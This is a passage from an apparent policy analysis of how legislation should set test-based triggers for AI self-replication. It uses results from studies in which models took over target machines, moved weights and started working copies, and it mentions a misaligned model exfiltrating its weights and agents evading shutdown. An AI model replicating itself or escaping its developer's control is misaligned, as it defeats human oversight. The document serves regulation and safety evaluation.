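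The premise about recall applies mainly to open-weight models. If a developer discovers that its closed model can replicate, it can restrict access or withdraw the model, provided no copy has got out. Once the weights are public, a duty to protect them is pointless. Air and colleagues note that all the models that copied themselves in their tests are publicly available. Two of them have fewer than 40 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer graphics cards by a standard the study takes from the research group Epoch AI. For open-weight models, any trigger that fires after release is too late, whatever it measures.

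Barnett and Thiergart give an example of a test that understated a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software vulnerability in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With Project Naptime's later harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The new harness alone would have moved the model from well below a 50% trigger to well above it.

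The gap is not always so large. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, two alternative harnesses, one of them OpenAI's own, seemed to do worse than the one METR already used. Raising the token budget beyond 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later agents may depend less on special tools, though they call this very uncertain. Careful testers may therefore get closer to a model's real ability than they did in 2024. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can never establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it.

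### Dating the rival triggers

The data allow a partial check of the remaining premise, that full success comes soon after the steps. Air and colleagues tested three releases from each of two companies on the same task, so each trigger can be dated by the release of the first tested model that would have met it.

| Trigger | Claude Opus models | GPT-5 series |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at taking full control of the target | by May 2025 (100%) | by August 2025 (96%) |
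| At least one working copy | May 2025 (2 of 36 runs) | March 2026 (12 of 36 runs) |
| 50% at putting the weights on the target | November 2025 (86%) | March 2026 (81%) |
| 50% at starting the copy | November 2025 (70%) | not met by March 2026 (33%) |
| 50% at full success | February 2026 (81%) | not met by March 2026 (33%) |

For the Claude models, the access trigger would have fired nine months before the trigger for 50% full success, and the trigger for moving the weights only three months before it. If safeguards take six months to prepare, a developer that started at the access trigger would have finished three months early. Starting at the weights trigger would have made the safeguards three months late, and waiting for 50% full success would have made them six months late.

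Nine months may be an underestimate. Opus 4 was the oldest Claude model in the study and took control of the target in every run, so an earlier model might have met the access trigger too.

A rule that requires a low pass rate on the whole sequence can fire as early as one that requires a high pass rate on a single step. Opus 4 produced a working copy in two of its 36 runs, so a rule that required one success would have fired in May 2025, when the access trigger did. Unlike the access trigger, it would not have covered GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, which nearly always took control of the target but never produced a working copy. A short test might also have missed Opus 4's ability, because at a success rate of about 6%, all of ten runs would fail more than half the time.

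The GPT results are less orderly. GPT-5 put the weights on the target in 43% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 26% and GPT-5.4 in 81%. The weights trigger would therefore have fired only with GPT-5.4, the same model that first produced a working copy, and so would have given no warning. A rule that used the top of the confidence interval would have fired in August 2025, seven months before GPT-5.4, because GPT-5's 20 successes in 47 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 57%. That rule would have had to stay in force once triggered, because GPT-5.1's results alone would not have triggered it.

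These dates support only rough conclusions. The nine-month figure comes from one family of models, and the other family had not reached 50% full success by March 2026. The targets were also easy, and stronger defences would have delayed both the access trigger and the full-success trigger, possibly by different amounts.

Air and colleagues also ran their tests after release. They published the results in May 2026, three months after the release of Opus 4.6. If nobody else had run such a test, every trigger the models had met would have fired only then. A trigger gives warning only if someone runs the test while the model is new. Even the release date may be too late for risks that arise inside the company. In its projections, METR allowed for the possibility that a developer uses a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release.

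### When precursors give little or no warning

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursor capabilities give reliable warning. They argue that companies' safety policies depend, openly or implicitly, on a "safety buffer", a gap between the precursors and the dangerous capability that is wide enough for testers to notice the precursors and prepare for the dangerous capability. They compare the intended course of events with two ways it could go wrong.

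In the intended case, testers detect a precursor and the company installs safeguards before the dangerous capability arrives. If the dangerous capability follows the precursor sooner than the company expected, it can arrive before the next scheduled test. If a single improvement produces both at once, the precursor gives no warning.

How well the Claude results fit the intended case depends on how often someone tests. A developer that tested every six months starting in May 2025 would have found in November that the weights trigger was met. It would not have tested again until May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 came out.

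The GPT results look more like the case with no gap, at least for the late steps. GPT-5.1 started a copy in one of 85 runs, and that copy never answered. GPT-5.4, released four months later, produced 12 working copies in 36 runs. Watching only the installation steps would have given almost no warning, although watching access would have given a signal since August 2025. The objection is therefore stronger against testing a short list of steps than against testing steps at all.

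The question is hard to answer for better harnesses. Barnett and Thiergart point out that improved elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous capability together. Guan and colleagues built a worm with ready-made tools for installing copies, the step at which general-purpose agents tended to fail. If somebody published a harness like that, existing models might go from rare to frequent success within days, with no new model to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

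A test after training may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart describe a misaligned model that gets past its developer's internal security and transfers its weights to an unmonitored server during training or internal use. To guard against this, the developer has to test unfinished versions of the model and put some safeguards in place based on a forecast.

None of this favours waiting for full success, because if precursors appear late, full success will appear no earlier. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which someone must act. A positive result on a step is therefore a good reason to start acting, though a negative result gives little assurance that waiting is safe.

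#### Two forecasts

In the Anthropic study of household devices, precursors did give some warning. On 12 October 2026, small models could do many of the steps but not reliably combine them, and Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. If the forecast is right, the warning lasted less than three months, which is better than the case with no gap but shorter than the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act.

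As of early December 2026, the forecast still has a few weeks to run. For it to come true, a small model would have to roughly match GLM-5.2, which got a model working on all eight machines in most trials. The closest evidence predates the forecast. In tests that Air and colleagues published in May, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of its runs. This makes the forecast more plausible, but Qwen3.6-27B had to set up one powerful machine rather than a network of weak ones.

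An earlier forecast shows that such extrapolations can underestimate progress. In November 2025, METR projected that by April 2026 OpenAI's models would have a time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of 13 hours and 25 minutes in the worst case. An Anthropic text reposted by the Chinese site 53AI gives METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, which existed by early May 2026, as at least 16 hours. This does not refute METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI, but a regulator who had applied the same worst case to the whole industry would have been wrong within months. Forecasts from trends are useful for deciding when to start preparing if they include a wide margin.

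### The case against triggers based on steps

Small web companies routinely rent servers, install software on them and charge clients for the result. Customers want agents that can do this work, and developers train their models to do it well. A trigger based on these skills would fire because a product had become better at its intended work.

Even skills that sound specific to replication have ordinary uses. In its November 2025 report, METR listed some long engineering jobs that it expected agents to fail more often than not over the next six months. One was to set up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures. A copy that has to survive needs this skill, but so does any company that runs a chatbot.

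A test for a skill that most capable agents have does little to identify the ones that can replicate. Suppose that five of 100 agents can replicate, and that all five pass a test of renting servers, as do 60 of the other 95. Then 8% of the agents that pass can replicate, compared with 5% of all agents, so the regulator learns only a little from a pass. Once the remaining 35 agents can rent servers too, every agent passes and the figure falls to 5%, which the regulator would have known without the test.

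Something similar is happening to thresholds for training computation. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the US government first used that figure in 2023. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and argues that it blurs the distinction between frontier models and other capable ones. A fixed threshold on ordinary skills could become over-inclusive even faster, since the average score on AISI's replication tasks rose from below 5% to above 60% in about two years.

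False alarms cause other problems. A company that sells an agent for managing hospital servers might have to guard its weights as if the model were about to escape, or make the product worse at managing servers to stay below the threshold. An authority that receives 200 notifications will probably read each one less carefully than it would have read five. Developers that have had several false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

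This objection is strong against triggers based on the earliest steps and weaker against those based on later steps. In the study by Air and colleagues, a 50% threshold would cover nine of the ten models if applied to access, but only four if applied to putting the weights on the target. All four produced at least one working copy.

Covering many models is a mistake only if most of them lack the ability to self-replicate. Seven of the nine models that met the access threshold produced at least one working copy. On targets this easy, the trigger would have covered many models largely because the ability was already common.

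Maldonado proposes a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities, which regulators would update as the technology advances so that it keeps covering a relatively small number of models. This makes sense for dangers that only the most capable models pose, but it works less well for replication, because a model can still copy itself after a competitor releases a better one. If regulators kept raising the threshold as the best models improved, the definition would eventually stop covering models that could still replicate.

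### How many things have to go right

Another argument for a demanding trigger is that replication outside a laboratory requires a system to do many difficult things well at once. In November 2025, METR concluded for this reason that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to achieve rogue replication, which includes evading shutdown, within the next six months if trends continued.

Reliability was a large part of the reason. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about 30 minutes at 80%. It also failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR estimated would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. A system that has to deceive a fraud team, keep its servers paid for and avoid the police cannot fail half its longer tasks. METR added that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Earlier agents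 could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also assessed a related risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that this risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

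That finding can support either side. If models still lack important abilities, a step-based trigger would burden developers before there is much danger. But if the lack of those abilities is the main thing keeping the risk low, little else will limit it once models gain them, and developers would need to have built the safeguards by then.

METR's 2025 reasoning shows why passing a few component tasks, or even copying onto an easy target, is far from enough for a model to survive in the real world. GPT-5.4's success in a third of its runs does not contradict this, because those copies did not have to pay for servers or avoid detection. By this reasoning, the end-to-end tests that now exist are early-warning tests. A regulator who accepts it could set a trigger at success on a weak target and still expect some time before a model could replicate against real defences.

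METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for the dangers it was assessing. At the faster of the two rates METR discusses, a doubling every four months, time horizons would grow from 2 hours and 42 minutes to more than 20 hours in a year, by November 2026. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, this would take until August 2027. METR said that a breakthrough could make its projection wrong, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified.

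The argument is weaker if people help. Air and colleagues consider the deliberate release of an AI worm by criminals or state-backed groups, as well as a model that acts on its own initiative. A criminal could open the accounts, pass the identity checks and supply the first few servers, after which the agent could spread without help. Far fewer things would have to go right than in the case METR describes.

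### What each mistake would cost

The choice between an early and a late trigger comes down to two kinds of error. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the law imposes a duty on a model that cannot replicate. Let M be the cost of a miss, in which it fails to impose the duty on a model that can. If p is the probability that the model can replicate, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of not acting is pM. It is better to act if

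$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 to 20 | about 5% |
| 1 to 100 | about 1% |

This probability is how sure a regulator needs to be that a model has the ability, however the law defines it, which is different from a pass rate. A model that produces a working copy in five of 100 runs has a 5% pass rate, but it can certainly produce one some of the time. If the law requires success in half of all runs, a regulator might be 5% sure that a model qualifies before anyone has seen it succeed once.

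The results from Air and colleagues give regulators a rough idea of how well reaching a step predicts full success. Only one of the nine models that met the access trigger (11%) went on to succeed fully in at least half of its runs, as did one of the four that met the weights trigger (25%). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, both figures are high enough to justify acting. If it is only four times as bad, only the figure for the weights trigger is high enough.

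But those figures are for weak targets. If only one in five models that pass such a test could do the same against real defences, the probabilities would fall to about 2% and 5%. At a ratio of 1 to 20, the access trigger would then be too early and the weights trigger about right. Ten related models are far too few to base a law on, and the one-in-five figure is invented, but a regulator who wants to defend a particular trigger will need estimates of this kind.

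A developer that gets an early warning is preparing partly for its next model, so p should include the chance that a model able to replicate will arrive before the safeguards could be ready, which makes p larger. A false alarm is also less wasteful, because safeguards built for a model that didn't need them may be useful for its successor. If Anthropic had started in May 2025 and taken six months, the main waste would have been maintaining the finished safeguards for three months before a model reached 50% in this test.

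A less burdensome duty is justified at a lower probability. Suppose the burden of delaying a release is one-twentieth of the harm the delay would prevent, and that repeating the tests every month and reporting the results is a tenth as burdensome as the delay. If monthly testing and reporting prevented the same harm, they would be justified once the probability exceeded about 0.5%.

It would probably prevent less, though. If a duty prevents only a share e of the harm, the condition becomes

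$$p > \frac{F}{F+eM}.$$

If a duty has a tenth of the cost and half of the benefit, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it has a tenth of both, the threshold stays at about 5%. A less costly duty therefore justifies an earlier trigger only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the cost, which monthly reports that nobody acts on would not do.

A miss also does more harm when the developer is about to publish the model's weights, since the developer can't take them back. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for a closed model and 100 times as bad for an open one, the threshold falls from about 5% to about 1%. The same test result could then justify a duty for the open model but not for the closed one.

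Nobody knows M, and anyone who makes it large enough can justify regulating every agent on the market. But a law with a fixed trigger contains a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if its drafters never considered the question. Using the formula in reverse reveals that judgement. A legislature that imposes a duty at a probability of 5% implies that a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while one that waits until 50% treats the two as equally bad.

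## Can the law attach different duties to partial and full success?

A legislature can use both early and late triggers, attaching light duties to success at necessary steps and heavier duties to success at more of the sequence. If a model managed some necessary steps, its developer would have to notify a regulator and test further. If it completed most of the sequence, the developer would have to secure the weights and restrict deployment. Full replication would bring the strictest duties, such as a ban on release. An early false alarm would then impose only a light burden, and developers would have time to prepare. The design works best if the law treats a test as evidence of a model's ability, not as its definition, and if an agency can update the thresholds.

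### Yellow lines, red lines and tripwires

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework of this kind in 2025. The laboratory's first report on applying it, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, explains that red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines mark threat scenarios that could contribute to them. The lines separate three zones:

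| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning. Models above the line would need more rigorous assurance than the basic testing required below it. The proposal depends on scientific consensus about where to draw the line, and there is none for replication.

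In July 2025 the laboratory put most models in the green zone for self-replication, some reasoning models in the yellow zone and none in the red. By March 2025, 11 systems had already passed the Fudan University group's self-replication test. If passing that test had counted as crossing the red line, developers would have had to suspend work on the models behind all 11. The zones therefore have little meaning without a specified test.

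Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, adds a scenario in which an agent faces persistent threats of termination. Its overview table describes the experiments but omits the zone ratings given in the first version. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes the later release, F1.5, as an incremental update, so the basic design is presumably the same.

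Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, works with "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, then specified safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research, but not replication. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

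Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for very damaging threats, such as those with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, and for safeguards that are difficult or costly. He sees no need for a tripwire if a safeguard is quick and cheap, because developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. This is a good argument for making notification of a regulator the lowest level of a graduated law. Notification takes little effort, so the law can require it on thin evidence.

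Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Developers would use cheaper tests most of the time, and a model that failed a cheap test of a prerequisite would probably fail the limit eval too. If a model passed the limit eval, the developer would have no practical way left to show that it lacked the dangerous capability, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it. For replication, the limit eval might be a complete run on a closed network where a team tries to find and remove the copies.

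*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests duties that would suit the lower levels. A company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run extra in-depth evaluations, perhaps with outside testers. The paper also describes ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a framework from British health and safety law. In its usual form, risks above an upper line are unacceptable and risks below a lower line need no further action. Between the two lines, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The middle level of a replication law could work the same way, which would be more flexible than a fixed list of safeguards but harder to enforce.

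Companies already use their own levels. Meta's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, has moderate, high and critical thresholds. The lower two depend on how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario, and the critical one applies only if the model would uniquely enable it. Meta argues that this avoids ascribing too much risk to a capability by itself. That is a fair objection to burdensome duties based on single steps, but much less so to a duty to report. Bengio and colleagues find that companies' frameworks differ in how they define tiers, how often they require tests, and whether they commit to deleting a model's weights or only to pausing development. A law that refers to a "high" level would therefore need to define it.

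### What extra levels cost

A law with three levels needs three thresholds and three sets of duties, and a developer can dispute each of them. Special rules for open-weight models would add more thresholds and duties. A large company can hire people to deal with this, but a small developer may not be able to. A first law should therefore probably have no more than three levels.

Developers may also come to regard the lowest level as normal if all their competitors are there too. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory put most models in its yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and it could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks.

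One remedy is to limit the notice duty to new results. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, discusses definitions that cover only models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand well, so models would drop out of the category as they became familiar. US law similarly applies special rules to industrial chemicals that are not on a government list of known substances. A novelty test could keep notifications from piling up, but it would be a bad way to decide which models need safeguards, because a model is no less able to copy itself once regulators are familiar with it.

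Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the full set of duties costs $30 million. With a single trigger at 50%, a developer whose model scores 51% could save $30 million by lowering the score two percentage points. If a graduated law splits that cost into $1 million for notice, a further $9 million for safeguards and another $20 million for the strictest duties, dropping one level saves at most $20 million. The incentive is weaker, but it exists at three thresholds instead of one. A developer might get below a threshold without making the model any safer, by testing it with a weaker harness or a shorter time limit. Occasional retests by outsiders, with their own harness, would make this riskier.

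### Does the test define the ability?

Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to early signs of autonomous replication "as defined by" a 50% success rate on its listed tasks. A commenter objected to this wording. If the test defines the ability, a model that fails lacks the ability by definition, even if it failed only because the testers did not draw out what it could do. The commenter suggested applying the 50% to the capabilities the tasks were supposed to measure.

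The objection is right, but the suggested wording only partly solves the problem, because measuring a success rate on a capability still requires choosing tasks. A statute can instead describe the ability in words and treat test results as evidence. Passing the tests would be enough to trigger the duty, but failing them would not be enough to rule it out. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the EU AI Act already treats training computation this way. Exceeding the threshold is enough to put a model in the Act's stricter class, but a model below the threshold can also be placed there.

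A developer could still contest a pass by showing, for example, that the copy ran only because the test software had started it. The developer would bear the burden of proof because it has the model and the records.

One advantage of defining the ability by the test is that developers know exactly when a duty applies, which matters if they can be fined for getting it wrong. A law could keep much of that certainty by protecting a developer from penalties if its model had failed a properly conducted test. The protection would end, and the developer would have to test again, when new evidence appeared, such as an incident or a published harness that made similar models much better at replicating.

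The wording also has to account for refusals and weak harnesses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, covered models that had certain dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting those abilities. Similar wording in a replication law would cover a model that could replicate with a slightly better harness and one that could replicate but had been trained to refuse.

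### Where the numbers belong

A pass rate could appear in the statute, in an agency's rules or in a technical standard. Statutes are the hardest to change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites US export controls, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the figure, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

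Agencies can change their rules more easily, but not quickly. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule, which takes from several months to several years. The rule usually can't take effect for at least another 30 days. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. At the faster rate of progress that METR has discussed, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double three times during a one-year rulemaking.

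An agency can shorten the process by skipping some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten it by setting a deadline or limiting the comment period in the statute.

Congress would have to give the agency explicit authority to define the terms. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. The paper illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which definition better fit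 the statute. If an agency decided that "able to replicate" meant success in one run out of 20, developers could bring a similar challenge unless Congress had told the agency to define the phrase.

That authority should not be too narrow. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency adjust the bill's figures for training computation but not replace them with another measure. If an agency could change only the 50% in a replication law, it would have to keep the original tasks even after every model passed them. The bill also had a useful fallback that would have kept the original figures in force if the agency had not issued its own by January 2027. A legislature can therefore put starting numbers in the statute without making them permanent.

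The statute should describe the ability and the duties, and the agency should choose the tests, pass rates and number of runs. Standards bodies are better suited to describing how to conduct a test than to making these choices, because they are slow and the companies bound by the result may influence them. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers could train or configure their models to score just below a published threshold. An agency could make this harder by publishing the type of test and the pass rate but keeping some of the tasks secret.

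### The example of precursor chemicals

US drug law imposes duties before anyone has made an illegal drug. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* has 42 entries on its List I and 11 on its List II. The lists include substances with many ordinary uses, such as acetone, toluene and iodine. A seller's duties do not depend on proof that the buyer intends to make drugs.

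For many of these chemicals, the duties start at a certain quantity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records* sets the threshold for domestic sales at 150 kilograms for acetone, 4 kilograms for benzaldehyde and 20 grams for ergotamine. Another 22 entries, including ephedrine, have no threshold, so the duties apply to a sale of any size.

The seller's duties increase with the grounds for suspicion. For a regulated sale, the seller must keep a record for two years. If the quantity is extraordinary, the payment method is uncommon or something else suggests illegal use, the seller must also report the sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration. If the agency has previously identified the buyer to the seller, the seller cannot complete the sale without approval.

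The rules also cover people who try to stay below a threshold. Multiple transactions within a calendar month are added together for most thresholds, and a seller with several branches must have a system for detecting customers who split their purchases among them. A replication law needs similar provisions, because a developer could split the abilities between agents. Air and colleagues did this for practical reasons when they had one Qwen agent break into a machine and another install the copy. A regulator who tested each agent separately might have found that neither could complete the sequence.

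The DEA's Administrator can add a chemical to the list or remove one by rule, but must publish a proposal at least 30 days before the rule. Anyone can petition for a change. The list has been amended 22 times, most recently in April 2026. An agency could maintain a list of replication tests in the same way.

The comparison fails in several respects. Anyone with a scale can check whether a drum holds 150 kilograms of acetone, but a model's pass rate depends on the harness, the target and the testers' effort. Acetone is also used up, and each new supply requires another sale, which the seller can record. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them indefinitely without any sale.

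The chemical rules also regulate transactions between people, whereas a replication trigger concerns what a model can do. In that respect, a rule requiring cloud companies to report unusual purchases of computing power would be closer to the chemical rules, and it would apply even if nobody had tested the model involved. The chemical rules show only that a government can write and update such a scheme, not that the scheme reduces the supply of drugs.

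### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or bill. Its numbers are starting points that an agency could change.

> 1. **Ability.** An AI system, including several agents working together, can replicate if, without human help, it can obtain computing power, install on it a working copy of itself or of another AI model able to repeat the process, and keep that copy running for seven days.
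> 2. **Tests.** Test results are evidence of this ability and do not define it. The developer must fix the number of runs in advance, complete at least 60 in which the system does not refuse, and report every run.
> 3. **Notice.** If, in at least 10% of runs, the system gets a model's weights onto a computer it has obtained for itself, the developer must notify the agency within 15 days and test the remaining steps.
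> 4. **Safeguards.** If the system produces a working copy on such a computer in any run, the developer must secure its weights, restrict its deployment, and obtain the agency's approval before publishing the weights. If it does so in at least half of runs, the developer must also test, within 90 days, whether copies survive for seven days while defenders try to remove them.
> 5. **Strict duties.** If the system replicates fully in any run, or the developer misses the deadline in paragraph 4, the developer must stop deploying the system until the agency approves.
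> 6. **Updates.** The agency may change the tests, steps and numbers in paragraphs 2 to 5 by rule. The numbers above apply until it does.

The minimum of 60 runs, about the number needed to rule out a 5% success rate, prevents a developer from avoiding the safeguards by running only a few tests. The clause would still apply to some much weaker models. A model with a 1% success rate has a 45% chance of producing at least one copy in 60 runs. That is acceptable for duties short of a ban, but a legislature that disagreed could require two or three successes.

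Three of the models that Air and colleagues tested would fare as follows. The counts leave out refusals.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the weights on the target | 20 of 47 | 27 of 48 | 35 of 36 |
| Produced a working copy | 0 of 47 | 16 of 48 | 29 of 36 |
| Level under the clause | notice | safeguards | safeguards, plus a survival test |

OpenAI would have to report GPT-5's results and test the installation steps, where the model got stuck. OpenAI could not yet rule out the safeguards level, because that requires 60 runs and there have been only 47.

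Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, so it reaches the safeguards level. But its weights are already public, so the clause would have helped only if Alibaba had been required to run the test before releasing them.

A law that requires tests only above a certain amount of training computation would probably not have covered Qwen3.6-27B. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 620 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law and about 62 trillion to reach the EU's 10^25. Alibaba trained its much larger Qwen3-max on 36 trillion, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A smaller model is also cheaper to test. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 60 one-hour runs, with a second chip for the target, would cost at most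 about $240. The engineers' time would cost far more, unless the agency supplied a standard test.

Paragraph 1 covers Claude Opus 4.6 even though it installed a Qwen model instead of itself, because the Qwen model could make further copies. Opus 4.6 also succeeded in well over half of its runs, and in a 60-run test it would fall below half only if it failed all 24 remaining runs. Anthropic would therefore have 90 days to test survival. Running 60 copies of the large Qwen model for a week would cost about $50,000 to $80,000 in chip rental, plus the cost of the defenders.

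The agency would also have to specify how well defended the target should be, because these results come from easy targets. If stronger defences cut the break-in rate to 20%, as imagined earlier, Opus 4.6 would succeed in about 17% of runs, so it would still need safeguards but not a survival test. GPT-5 would get the weights onto the target in about 9% of runs, just below the 10% threshold for notice.
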